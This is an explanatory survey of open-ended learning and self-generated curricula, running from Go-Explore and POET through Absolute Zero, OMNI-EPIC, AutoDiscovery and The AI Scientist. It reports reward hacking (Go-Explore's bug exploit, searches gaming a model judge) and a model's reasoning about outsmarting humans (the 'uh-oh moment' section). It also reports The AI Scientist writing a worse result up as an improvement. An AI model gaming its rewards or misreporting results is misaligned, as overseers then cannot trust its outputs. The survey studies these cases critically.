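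That effort suggests that people control the measure better than they control the ways of satisfying it. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, Go-Explore found a little-known bug that lets a player stay in a treasure room and collect gems indefinitely. Of the 57 runs in 2019 that completed the first level, 51 produced a top-scoring path that exploited the bug, and the researchers filtered out such paths before choosing which ones to train a network on. People set the goal in these searches, which are free mostly in how they reach it, and may find out afterwards that they described the goal badly.

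A fixed grid also limits how open-ended the search can be. Once every reachable cell holds its best possible occupant, an observer can learn nothing more from the search, so it is open-ended for a limited time at most under the definition Hughes and colleagues proposed. Novelty search has no grid to fill, but Lehman and Stanley concede that it could go on forever producing robots that stop at slightly different points in the maze, which would not impress an observer.

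These methods also don't need a curious agent. The program that breeds the agents computes the novelty score. A maze robot can sense walls and the goal, but not where earlier robots finished. The original Go-Explore explores by pressing buttons at random, and the network it trains afterwards learns only to score points. Intelligent Go-Explore comes closer to using a curious agent, because a language model deliberately picks the states that look most likely to lead somewhere new. But the model does this because its instructions tell it to explore, and they also tell it to consider whether a new state is relevant to the task.

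## Systems that set their own tasks

Quality-diversity search and Go-Explore search for new answers to problems that people set. Other systems also produce the problems. They train on a self-generated curriculum, a sequence of tasks that the system makes or selects as its ability grows.

Setting tasks at the right difficulty is hard. An agent that learns by trial and error gains nothing from tasks it always completes or tasks it never completes. If it never completes a task, it never earns a reward, so training has no successful behavior to reinforce. The useful tasks lie in between, and they change as the agent improves.

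### POET: obstacle courses that grow with their walkers

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, bred obstacle courses alongside the agents that have to cross them. The agent is a simulated two-legged robot that senses the ground ahead and earns points for moving forward. A fall costs 100 points and ends the attempt. A few numbers define each course: the height of its stumps, the width of its gaps, the height and number of its steps, and the roughness of the ground. Each course is paired with its own neural network, which controls the robot there. POET starts with flat ground and an untrained network, then repeats three operations:

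1. **Mutation.** At intervals, the program copies courses on which the paired network scores at least 200, and randomly changes some of their numbers. It keeps a new course only if the network inherited from the parent scores between 50 and 300 on it, and it gives priority to courses unlike earlier ones. The program holds up to 20 courses and drops the oldest to make room.
2. **Training.** Each network practises on its own course. The program tests 512 slightly altered copies of the network and shifts the original towards the copies that scored well.
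3. **Transfer.** The program regularly tries each network on the other courses. If a visitor beats the network already there, it takes over.

The limits of 50 and 300 form a minimal criterion, like the one in Chromaria. A course counts as solved at 230 points, so POET can accept courses that no current network can finish, as long as one network can get partway through.

Wang and colleagues took five courses that POET had invented and solved, and trained new networks directly on each one. The best scores ranged from 13.6 to 39.6. The robots typically walked up to the first serious obstacle and stopped, which earned a few points and avoided the penalty for falling. In a stronger control, the researchers gradually raised the difficulty from flat ground towards a chosen POET course. This curriculum often reached the easier targets but fell well short of the harder ones.

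These comparisons favour POET, because the researchers chose the targets from courses it had already solved. They say some after-the-fact analysis is unavoidable for an algorithm that has no target of its own. The computing budget for the gradual control also covered only the target's line of descent, not the other courses POET was training on at the same time. A fairer test compares POET with a version that has transfer switched off. In three runs, that version solved none of the courses in the hardest category, which full POET did solve.

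Transfer helps because what a network learns on one course can improve its performance on another. In one case, a robot on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. POET created a variant of the course with small stumps, where crouching made the robot stumble, and after several hundred rounds the network training there learned to stand up and jump. POET then copied this network back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349. The crouching network reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

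### Choosing tasks by regret

People chose POET's score limits by hand. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) wanted a measure that adjusts itself. Developers leave some features of an environment open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and an algorithm sets them. Setting them at random rarely produces anything like a maze, and an algorithm rewarded for the agent's failures soon walls off the goal.

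Their method, PAIRED, trains three networks. One builds mazes. The other two try to solve them: the protagonist, which is the agent the developers want, and the antagonist, which is on the builder's side. The builder's reward is the protagonist's regret:

> Regret = U(antagonist) − U(protagonist)

Here U is the reward an agent collects in the maze, which is higher the sooner it reaches the goal. Strictly, regret measures how far an agent's reward falls short of the best possible policy's, but that policy is unknown, so the antagonist stands in for it. Some made-up scores show the effect.

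| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| One wall to walk round | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Long labyrinth | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A builder rewarded only for the protagonist's failures would get the same reward for each of the last three mazes. A builder rewarded for regret gets nothing for the impossible maze and does best by choosing the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails. Once the protagonist can walk round a wall, the regret for that maze falls to zero and the builder has to move on to the labyrinth.

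Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on mazes designed by people. PAIRED agents solved Labyrinth in 40% of trials and Maze, which is harder, in 18%. Agents trained against a builder that was itself trained to make them fail solved Labyrinth in 10% of trials and never solved Maze. Agents trained on random layouts solved neither. Each figure comes from only 50 trials, but the ordering fits the theory.

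Later work found two problems with regret. One arises in tasks where the agent cannot eliminate it. Suppose a maze's goal lies behind one of two identical doors, chosen at random. The best policy for any particular maze goes straight to the right door, but an agent that cannot see through doors has to guess, so some regret always remains. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) showed that the builder can end up proposing only tasks of this kind, and learning then stalls even though the agent could still improve elsewhere. Curiosity rewards have much the same fault when an agent watches television static, because the reward never runs out.

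The other problem is measuring regret. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) found that the regret estimates used in working systems tracked the agent's success rate rather than regret. As a result, agents spent much of their training on tasks they had already mastered.

### Choosing tasks by success rate

Rutherford and colleagues' remedy was to train on tasks that the agent solves sometimes but not always. If the agent succeeds in a proportion p of its attempts, the score for the task is

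> p(1 − p) = ¼ − (p − ½)²

The squared term is never negative, so the score peaks at ¼ when p is one half. It falls to zero for tasks the agent always fails or always solves. A task solved one time in ten or nine times in ten scores 0.09. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) notes that the score is also the variance of a pass-or-fail result. Two attempts at the same task end differently with probability 2p(1 − p), so a high score means the agent often has both a success and a failure to learn from.

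Researchers call this score learnability, although in Hughes's definition of open-endedness, learnability concerns whether an observer can predict future artifacts. The score is easy to compute, and newer systems such as the one in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) use it to choose training levels. But it can be high even when a task has nothing to learn. A task that depends on guessing a coin toss would always get the top score, because its success rate stays at one half.

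### AdA: selecting from 25 billion tasks

DeepMind's AdA agent shows what task selection can do on a large scale. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes its training in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world. Each task combines a world (a layout of terrain and objects) with a game (a goal and some rules). One rule might be that when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both vanish and a purple cube appears. The agent often can't see all the rules and has to find the hidden ones by experiment. The designers generated 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games in advance, which gives 25 billion possible tasks.

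Most of these tasks would be too hard or too easy for the agent at any given moment, so the team tried two ways of selecting them. One compares the agent's score on a task with that of a policy that does nothing, and uses the task only if the scores meet certain conditions. The other keeps a fixed-size archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret. It periodically tests new tasks and replaces the lowest entry whenever a new task beats it. Both methods did much better than picking tasks at random, and the archive did best. Tasks also grew more complex during training, although neither method selected for complexity.

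During testing, AdA's network no longer changes, but the agent can remember its earlier trials at the same task. On more than 80% of 1,000 unseen tasks, it scored higher when it had more trials. On most of 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA improved from trial to trial at least as steeply as human players did. The humans played with a lagging display, so the comparison of absolute scores is less reliable. AdA failed a few tasks that the humans could solve, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which rarely happens in XLand.

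AdA's novelty levelled off after about a month, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to the limited variety of the tasks and the size of the network. AdA's results support this, because a larger pool of tasks and a larger network each raised its scores. Hughes and colleagues expect POET to level off too, once its agents can cross every course its settings allow. Wang and colleagues had already acknowledged that limit, which arises because each obstacle has a maximum size.

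### Language models that write their own problems

Language models can describe new tasks in words or code, so systems that use them aren't limited to a fixed set of obstacles and rules. An early example, *Voyager* (2023), plays the video game Minecraft. At each stage, the program gives a language model a description of what the player is carrying, what is nearby, and which tasks it has completed or failed. The model then uses its general knowledge to propose a next task that the player should be ready for. Voyager keeps a library of skills that have worked so it can reuse them, but the language model itself doesn't change.

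In the newer systems, the model sets its own tasks. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a single language model both to write programming puzzles, as a proposer, and to answer them, as a solver. Each puzzle involves a program, an input and an output. The solver gets two of the three and has to work out the third. When the program is missing, it gets several example inputs and outputs and a short hint. The only example the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

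In each round of training, the proposer sees a few earlier puzzles and writes a different one. The computer runs the puzzle's program to get the correct output, and rejects the program if it crashes, uses forbidden software packages or gives different outputs on two runs. The last check is meant to keep the answers verifiable, but it also rules out most coin-toss puzzles. The solver then attempts the puzzle several times and earns a reward for each correct answer. If the solver's success rate is p, the proposer earns 1 − p, or nothing if p is 0 or 1. Reinforcement learning then updates the model for both roles.

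This reward is highest for the hardest puzzles that the solver ever gets right, although Zhao and colleagues say it favours puzzles of moderate difficulty. The table compares the reward with p(1 − p), assuming eight attempts per puzzle.

| Correct answers out of 8 | p(1 − p) | Absolute Zero's proposer reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.125 |
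| 8 | 0 | 0 |

The next table gives average scores on standard coding and mathematics tests. The comparison models were also trained by reinforcement learning from the same starting models, but on problems that people had selected.

| Starting model | Before training | Absolute Zero | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 20.5 |

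Self-written puzzles were clearly better for the model that already specialised in code, and slightly worse for the other two. Training on code puzzles also raised the coding model's mathematics average by 15.2 points, which suggests it learned more than tricks for one kind of puzzle. "Zero data" describes only this stage of training, because all three models had already learned from huge amounts of human text and code.

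It is less clear how much the proposer's reward contributes. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and prompted the model for new puzzles, the first model in the table still scored 45.4, keeping about four-fifths of the full gain. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) nevertheless calls the proposer the critical component of Absolute Zero. The two findings are compatible if the supply of new puzzles matters more than training the model to write them. The 2025 paper also concludes that the starting model limits how well the trained model can reason.

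### The "uh-oh moment"

Zhao and colleagues also reported several worrying outputs from the version based on Llama. In one, the model's reasoning while writing a puzzle called for an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted" program "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers called this the "uh-oh moment" and concluded that self-training systems still need human oversight.

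The passage is weak evidence that the model had a goal of outwitting anyone. Its instructions were to write a puzzle that demanded deep reasoning and that a "test subject" would attempt as an IQ test, and difficulty was one of the listed criteria. The output reads like an exaggerated version of that request. But it does show a gap in the design. The rewards depend on format, valid programs and correct answers, so they don't discourage a model from reasoning this way if the puzzle works.

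### Running out of new problems

Researchers have since extended the method to other subjects, and the versions differ mainly in what checks the answers. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains search agents on questions they write themselves, using a search tool as the source of evidence. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) starts from theorems that a model has failed to prove. The model writes simpler, related theorems to practise on, and the program Lean checks its formal proofs.

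Some systems work without an outside checker. *SPADE* (2026), in a survey of the field, describes one called Self-Questioning Language Models, in which a model starts with only a topic and uses majority votes among its own answers to decide whether a problem is at the right level. These votes can't catch a mistake the model makes every time, because all its answers agree. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) adds that without a measure of success, the proposer can't match tasks to the solver's ability, so its tasks may swing between trivial and impossible.

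Even with a sound measure of difficulty, the problems can become repetitive. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) studied R-Zero, a system that also relies on the solver's agreement with itself, and found that its proposer stagnated early in training, at about the time the solver had stopped improving in earlier work. *R-Diverse* (2026) identifies a "diversity illusion", which *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) explains as problems that look different but repeat the same content. A success rate can't reveal this repetition, because a thousand versions of one puzzle may all have a success rate of one half. This is one reason some researchers ask a foundation model to judge what is interesting.

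*CompassPlay* (2026) instead rewards the proposer when training on a new problem would push the solver's internal settings in the same direction as training on a set of reference problems. For coding, the reference problems are a fixed outside collection with known solutions. The proposer never sees them, but its reward still depends on them. This may well improve training, but it gives up some of the independence that Absolute Zero claimed.

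### Goals of its own, or tasks from a fixed space?

In the older systems, people fixed both the range of tasks and the measure of success. POET can invent a course with wider gaps, but the robot earns its reward on every course for moving forward. Wang and colleagues left inventing new reward functions to future work. AdA receives its goal as part of each task, and the selection program chooses its tasks. Voyager comes closer to setting its own tasks, since a language model chooses what to do next, but the designers' prompt stated that the ultimate goal was to "discover as many diverse things as possible".

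These systems are no longer much limited by the range of tasks they can set. Absolute Zero writes its puzzles in Python, which can express any computation, although its designers allow only three types of puzzle and exclude programs that use randomness. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) goes further, describing a system that searches the space of all computable processes, rather than a list drawn up by designers, for data that would help a model learn. Neither the generator that produces this data nor the model that learns from it trains on any natural data.

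The designers still decide what counts as a good task. Cao and Yang (2026) argue in *Beyond Fixed Representations* that current AI works within a frame supplied from outside, including its concepts, the solutions it may consider and the test of success. They see the test as the deeper problem, because the value of a new concept may become clear only through later work that the concept makes possible. On this view, Absolute Zero can invent endless puzzles but can't decide that difficulty is the wrong thing to look for. That seems right about the training procedure. It is weaker evidence about whether the system can have goals of its own, since people also have purposes they didn't choose from scratch.

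A puzzle that the model sets itself is a temporary task, and the proposer's reward, like an intrinsic reward, doesn't determine what final goal the trained model has, if any. Training could leave the model with a lasting preference for hard problems, a habit of writing them when asked, or an interest in reward itself. One theory predicts that varied training will favour the last of these. Test scores in coding and mathematics can't distinguish between these outcomes. Researchers would have to check whether the trained model kept writing hard problems when nobody had asked for them and writing them no longer earned a reward.

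## Letting a foundation model judge what is interesting

Any system with a large enough supply of tasks can spend its time on near-copies of what it has already learned. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that endlessly learns to rearrange silverware in slightly new ways. Each arrangement is new and learnable, but learning it would not count as progress.

*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) reviews several attempts to write a formula for what is interesting. A program can seek out rarely visited states, but learning stagnates once it has visited everything about equally often. It can instead look for whatever most reduces the total number of bits needed to store its model of the world and the data. That captures part of what scientists like about a good theory, but a pattern in the silverware counts as much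 as a law of physics if it saves as many bits.

A search will also exploit any gap between the formula and what its designers meant. Zhang and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. The maze robots scored well on novelty by wandering off in ever new directions, and the agents scored well on surprise by watching static, but neither learned anything useful.

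### OMNI: asking a language model

OMNI replaces the formula with a model of interestingness, a foundation model that judges which new tasks or ideas people would find worth pursuing. People often write about what interests and bores them, so Zhang and colleagues expect a model trained on that writing to have learned what people find interesting.

The system has the agent practise most on tasks where it shows learning progress, measured as the difference between its recent success rate and a slower-moving average. A language model then reads a description of the world, a list of what the agent already does well and a few examples of good choices, and labels the other tasks as interesting or boring. The system multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001. If 15 interesting and 90 boring tasks all showed equal progress, the agent would spend 86% of its practice on boring tasks without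 the labels and 0.6% with them.

Zhang and colleagues used these numbers of tasks in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, and added 1,023 impossible tasks as a further distraction. They also tested OMNI in BabyAI, a grid world with chains of instructions, and AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen. The table shows the median number of tasks learned over ten runs.

| Tasks learned | Random choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
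|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting tasks (of 15) | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, interesting and boring (of 105) | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI (of 1,364) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR (no fixed list) | 0 | 2 | 13 |

OMNI learned more of the boring tasks too, presumably because an agent good at collecting wood can also collect seven pieces of it. In the kitchen, GPT-4 invented the tasks and wrote code to check them, while the other two methods drew random tasks that were mostly too hard. The kitchen comparison is therefore as much evidence that GPT-4 proposes feasible tasks as it is evidence that GPT-4 proposes interesting ones.

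Judging what was interesting in Crafter was also fairly easy. Zhang and colleagues made the boring tasks by adding a number to an interesting one, as in "collect 7 wood". OMNI still did well in further tests that used synonyms and combinations of tasks. It did almost as well with the language model as with an ideal judge, but the researchers had decided what counted as interesting. Spotting repetition is much easier than telling a promising research question from a dull one.

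### OMNI-EPIC: writing the worlds as well

Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, removed the fixed environment. Their system writes each new world in code:

1. The program picks a random task from its archive, which starts with three simple ones, and retrieves the most similar tasks, both solved and failed.
2. A language model reads them and describes a new task that should be interesting and within the agent's reach.
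3. The model turns the description into Python code for the simulated world, the reward, the end of an attempt and a test of success. If the code fails to compile, the model sees the error message and tries again, up to five times.
4. A second model of interestingness compares the task with its nearest neighbours in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly new.
5. A simulated robot trains on the task, starting from the network that solved the most similar earlier one.
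6. Solved tasks join the archive. After a failure, the language model adjusts the task or its reward. If the robot keeps failing, the task joins the archive marked as failed.

In a run of 200 rounds, the system's tasks progressed from kicking a ball and crossing a bridge to using moving platforms and levers and clearing dishes from restaurant tables. To save computing time, Faldor and colleagues skipped training in this run and assumed the robot solved every task. They also did five shorter runs with training. In the one they describe in detail, the robot solved 16 tasks and failed 6, and the second check rejected 1. After the robot failed to push a box onto a moving platform, later tasks with platforms didn't involve pushing.

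Tasks were significantly less varied when Faldor and colleagues removed the archive, and also when they removed the judgements of interest. The second change removed both the request for interesting tasks in step 2 and the check in step 4. The check rejected only one task in 23 in the detailed run, so the request probably accounted for most of the difference in variety.

The evidence that the tasks were interesting is partly circular. Faldor and colleagues counted the tasks that were both solvable and interesting, but they used a foundation model to judge which were interesting. A system that generates tasks one model rates as interesting should score well with a similar model. Fifty human participants agreed with the success test 72.7% of the time, but they were judging whether the robot had done the task, not whether the task was interesting.

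### When the search learns to please the judge

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) did ask people to check a model's judgements. It uses MAP-Elites to evolve short texts, such as stories about a spy and a politician. A language model writes variations on a stored text, scores their quality and places each one in the grid, for example by where it falls between romance and horror. The quality score comes from the probability the model assigns to "yes" when asked whether the text is good.

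This method clearly beat four alternatives on the model's own scores, but human readers saw much less difference. On a combined score for quality and variety, they gave it 0.772, against 0.767 for repeatedly sampling from one fixed prompt, and they rated the individual texts from the fixed prompt higher. The readers were co-authors and their colleagues, who didn't know which method had produced which text. They agreed with the model about a text's category 83% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other.

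The model's quality scores mostly matched the readers' ratings, but the correlation dropped for scores between 0.995 and 1. The paper suggests that the search may have found phrasings that the model scored highly and people did not. MAP-Elites keeps only the highest-scoring text in each cell, so it tends to collect the texts that the model judges least reliably.

Zhang and colleagues expect the same to happen to any model of interestingness once a system optimises against it. They propose retraining the model on new human ratings as often as necessary. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* suggests using several models whose blind spots differ. Both ideas are sensible, but retraining needs a steady supply of human judgement, which the language model was supposed to replace.

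### Bayesian surprise, a measure without taste

In *AutoDiscovery*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) describe a system, developed by the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, that looks for results that change a language model's beliefs. It doesn't try to judge which results are interesting, because, they argue, scientists disagree too much about that for a machine to imitate their judgment reliably.

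AutoDiscovery receives a dataset but no research question. GPT-4o proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs code to test it, and reads the result. The program asks the model n times whether the hypothesis is true before it sees the evidence, and n times afterwards. If k₀ of the earlier answers and k₁ of the later ones are "true", the model's belief before and after is

> Prior: Beta(1 + k₀, 1 + n − k₀)
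>
> Posterior: Beta(1 + k₀ + k₁, 1 + 2n − k₀ − k₁)

A Beta distribution spreads belief over the possible values of θ, the probability that the data support the hypothesis. The mean of Beta(a, b) is a/(a + b). Bayesian surprise is the distance between the two distributions, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

> BS = ∫ P(θ | evidence) · ln [P(θ | evidence) / P(θ)] dθ

It is zero if the belief stays the same and grows as the belief shifts. The program counts a result as surprising only if the mean also crosses 0.5, meaning the model switches which way it leans. The search gets a reward of 1 for a surprising result and 0 for any other. Here are four invented cases with n = 10.

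| "True" before | "True" after | Prior mean | Posterior mean | BS | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 2.43 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 3.89 | 0 |

The model's belief changes most in the last row, but the search earns no reward because the posterior pools the earlier answers with the later ones. If the earlier answers are unanimous, the later ones must be unanimous the other way before the change counts. The reward therefore favours overturning weak beliefs over firm ones, although overturning a firm belief would usually be the bigger discovery.

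The program arranges hypotheses in a tree, where each one leads to follow-ups. It gives priority to branches that have often produced surprises, with a bonus for those it has rarely visited. On 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, this search found 5–29% more surprises than other search methods, with a limit of 500 hypotheses per dataset.

Agarwal and colleagues then ran the same search with different rewards and showed more than 500 of the resulting hypotheses to people with master's degrees or doctorates in science and technical subjects. The last two columns give average ratings between 0 and 1.

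| What the search rewarded | Surprised the experts | Interesting | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 67% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model calls the result surprising | 11% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model calls it interesting | 15% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model calls it useful | 21% | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Measuring the change in the model's answers worked far better than asking it whether it was surprised. But people did not consider the findings that surprised them more interesting or useful than the rest. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too vague to guide a search. The experts may also have rated too generously for their scores to distinguish the methods, or surprise and interest may be different things and this reward finds only surprise. The system also still relies on human taste, since GPT-4o is instructed to be a curious researcher and think of a "creative and interesting"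 experiment.

AutoDiscovery is closer to a knowledge-seeking agent than OMNI is, because OMNI's agents earn rewards only for finishing tasks. However, surprise guides AutoDiscovery's search program and doesn't train GPT-4o to pursue any goal. The original system also doesn't learn from what it finds. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that it treats surprise as fixed, so a result can count as a surprise even when earlier findings should have led the model to expect it. The 2026 system feeds earlier evidence into the model's prior beliefs and searches for more varied hypotheses. It accumulated 30.62% more surprise on average than the original search, measured against those updated beliefs.

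### Do models share scientists' taste?

Automated research systems such as The AI Scientist use a language model to score their own ideas, so it matters whether ideas that look good lead to good research. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), more than 100 natural language processing researchers wrote ideas or reviewed them without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them. The reviewers judged the model's ideas to be more novel than the researchers' and slightly less feasible.

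In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, the same team (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas, each from either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. The table gives average scores out of 10.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
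|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Once the projects were carried out, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas ended up below the human ideas, but with only 43 projects that difference could be chance. Reviewers who saw only the ideas had often assumed that the method would work, while reviewers of the finished papers could see the results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. The AI ideas also tended to include expensive studies with human raters, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring in six projects. Leaving those six out didn't change the conclusions.

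These results weaken the case for using interest as a reward. The correlation between excitement before and after the work was −0.32 among the 24 AI ideas and 0.21 among the 19 human ideas. With so few projects, neither figure is reliably different from zero. But if experts' first impressions predict results this poorly, a model that copied those impressions perfectly would also be a poor guide. Si and colleagues tested only ideas about prompting language models, and they used a 2024 model that is far behind current ones. The gap between human and AI ideas may have changed since then, but untested ideas are probably still as hard to judge.

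*A Matter of Interest* (2025) compared models with people more directly, asking both how interesting they found various mathematics problems. The models that agreed most with people about human-written problems did not reliably agree most about AI-written ones. A system like OMNI-EPIC has to judge AI-written tasks, so testing its judge on human-written tasks may not be enough. More elaborate ways of choosing topics don't necessarily produce more interesting ideas. For *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (2024), more than 100 leaders of research groups rated over 4,400 AI-written ideas. They found ideas based on pairs of concepts from a map of 58 million papers no more interesting than ideas the model generated from titles alone.

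The best evidence on the other side comes from *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), which trained a judge on citations. The judge could predict which papers would have more impact, including papers from later years and from fields it hadn't trained on. Training still improved its predictions when the papers being compared had similar authors, institutions, dates and topics, so it hadn't just learned to favour famous laboratories. The tests on later papers also partly answer a worry in *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) that a language model may be remembering which results became well known instead of judging the results themselves. But citations capture only a narrow kind of taste, because they show what other researchers took up, which depends partly on fashion.

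Models also tend to propose certain kinds of ideas more often than people do. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, took 11,683 published papers and reconstructed the earlier work each built on. They gave summaries of that earlier work to nine models and asked for a new idea. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas were proposals to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ones. People more often replaced one part of a method or separated two things that others had treated as one.

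Asking for extended reasoning worsened the bias toward connecting ideas in both models that Chen and colleagues tested, and in one it raised the share of such ideas from 50% to 71%. The instructions asked for gaps across the papers, which might invite connections, but they found the same bias with other wordings. Their comparison is also a little unfair to the models, since the human ideas had all survived months of work and peer review, while the models answered once.

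### Recognising a real departure

OMNI-EPIC's critics doubt that a model that learned what is interesting from past writing can guide a search toward something new. In Science News' *Can we train AI to be creative?*, the Oxford computer scientist Jakob Foerster objects that such systems aren't truly open-ended. He thinks their inventiveness is limited because their language models learned from human data and no longer change. Julian Togelius of New York University calls language models "super normie", though he adds that this may help when the aim is something new but not too new.

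Faldor and colleagues reply that they searched online for the environments their system had written and couldn't find them. They add that even familiar tasks would be useful for training. They also hypothesise that a model that keeps reading a growing archive of discoveries might make good judgements well outside the human data it was trained on, though their longest run stopped after 200 rounds. Jeff Clune, who leads the laboratory behind both OMNI systems, told Science News that a good open-ended algorithm might eventually "depart from its human origins".

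The reply is right that the archive changes what counts as new, because the judge compares each task with earlier ones. But the archive doesn't obviously change the standard for what is worthwhile, which still comes from the judge's original training. For concepts like entropy, which proved useful only in later work, Cao and Yang suggest keeping apparently useless ideas long enough for a use to appear. MAP-Elites does something similar when it keeps a slow robot in its own cell, whereas OMNI-EPIC discards a task as soon as its judge rates it uninteresting.

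Keeping everything has drawbacks, however. Intelligent Go-Explore succeeded less often when its archive had no filter, and a research system that must pay for every experiment can't follow up every odd idea. Human reviewers also have to choose, and they sometimes reject work that later proves important, so it would be unfair to demand that a model never miss an important new idea. Models can also produce results that people had not reached. *What makes a theorem interesting?* notes that an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in 2026. But Erdős had already chosen the question, so the result is little evidence that a model would have chosen an equally good one.

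## Automated scientists and how far curiosity drives them

An automated scientist is a system that takes research from idea to written result with little or no human work in between. Developers often describe these systems in terms of curiosity and exploration. Whether those terms fit depends on who picks the questions and what determines which results the system keeps.

The best documented example is The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with university researchers in Britain and Canada. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) presented it in *The AI Scientist* as the first system to automate machine-learning research from end to end. Jeff Clune, who worked on MAP-Elites, Go-Explore and OMNI, is one of the paper's senior authors, and the system's design borrows from that research.

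### One cycle of The AI Scientist

The 2024 version starts from a template that people write. It contains a small working experiment, such as code that trains a tiny language model on Shakespeare, along with a plotting script and a blank paper in conference format. People also supply one or two example ideas. The system then goes through five steps, all of which rely on a general-purpose language model:

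1. The model reads an archive of earlier ideas and proposes a new one, with a plan for testing it. It rates its own idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility.
2. It searches Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, and discards the idea if it finds something too similar.
3. A coding assistant called Aider edits the template and runs up to five experiments in turn. If the code crashes, Aider reads the error message and gets up to four more attempts. After each experiment it writes notes, as in a laboratory journal, and revises the plan.
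4. Aider fills in the blank paper section by section from the notes and plots. The system runs up to 20 rounds of searches for work to cite, cuts repetition and fixes formatting errors.
5. A model reviews the paper under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and decides whether to accept it.

The system is designed to add each reviewed paper to the archive and use its score to inform the next idea, so that later work can build on earlier discoveries. Lu and colleagues instead generated all the ideas without waiting for the reviews, because this was faster and cheaper. The papers scored no worse on average, but these runs don't test whether the system can build on its own findings, which is the part of the design that would make it open-ended.

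The example they examine most closely concerns diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. The system proposed splitting the noise-removing network into two branches, one for overall shape and one for local detail. It rated the idea 9 for interestingness and 8 for both novelty and feasibility, then ran the experiments and wrote an 11-page paper. On a set of points in the shape of a dinosaur, the error fell by 12.8%, from 0.989 to 0.862. On another dataset the error rose from 0.090 to 0.093, which the paper reported as a "3.3% improvement". The paper also named the wrong hardware, because the model had no information about what was used, and a coding mistake meant the local branch didn't receive the enlarged input it was supposed to.

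The automated reviewer gave this paper 5 out of 10 and rejected it. Lu and colleagues thought the improvement was real but doubted the paper's explanation for it. They compared the system to a junior researcher who can carry out an idea competently without fully understanding why it works.

The table gives the results for all three templates with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model that wrote the best papers. In "grokking", a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples. For comparison, human reviewers give the average accepted NeurIPS paper a score of about 6.

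| Template | Ideas | Judged novel | Finished papers | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion models | 51 | 49 | 38 | 3.82 | 6 |
| Language models | 52 | 50 | 20 | 4.05 | 5 |
| Grokking | 51 | 47 | 25 | 3.44 | 5 |

Each paper cost about $10 to $15, and a batch of around 50 ideas took about 12 hours on eight high-end chips. The model judged 146 of its 154 ideas to be novel, but its novelty check was probably too lenient. Lu and colleagues report that different runs, and even different models, often produced very similar ideas.

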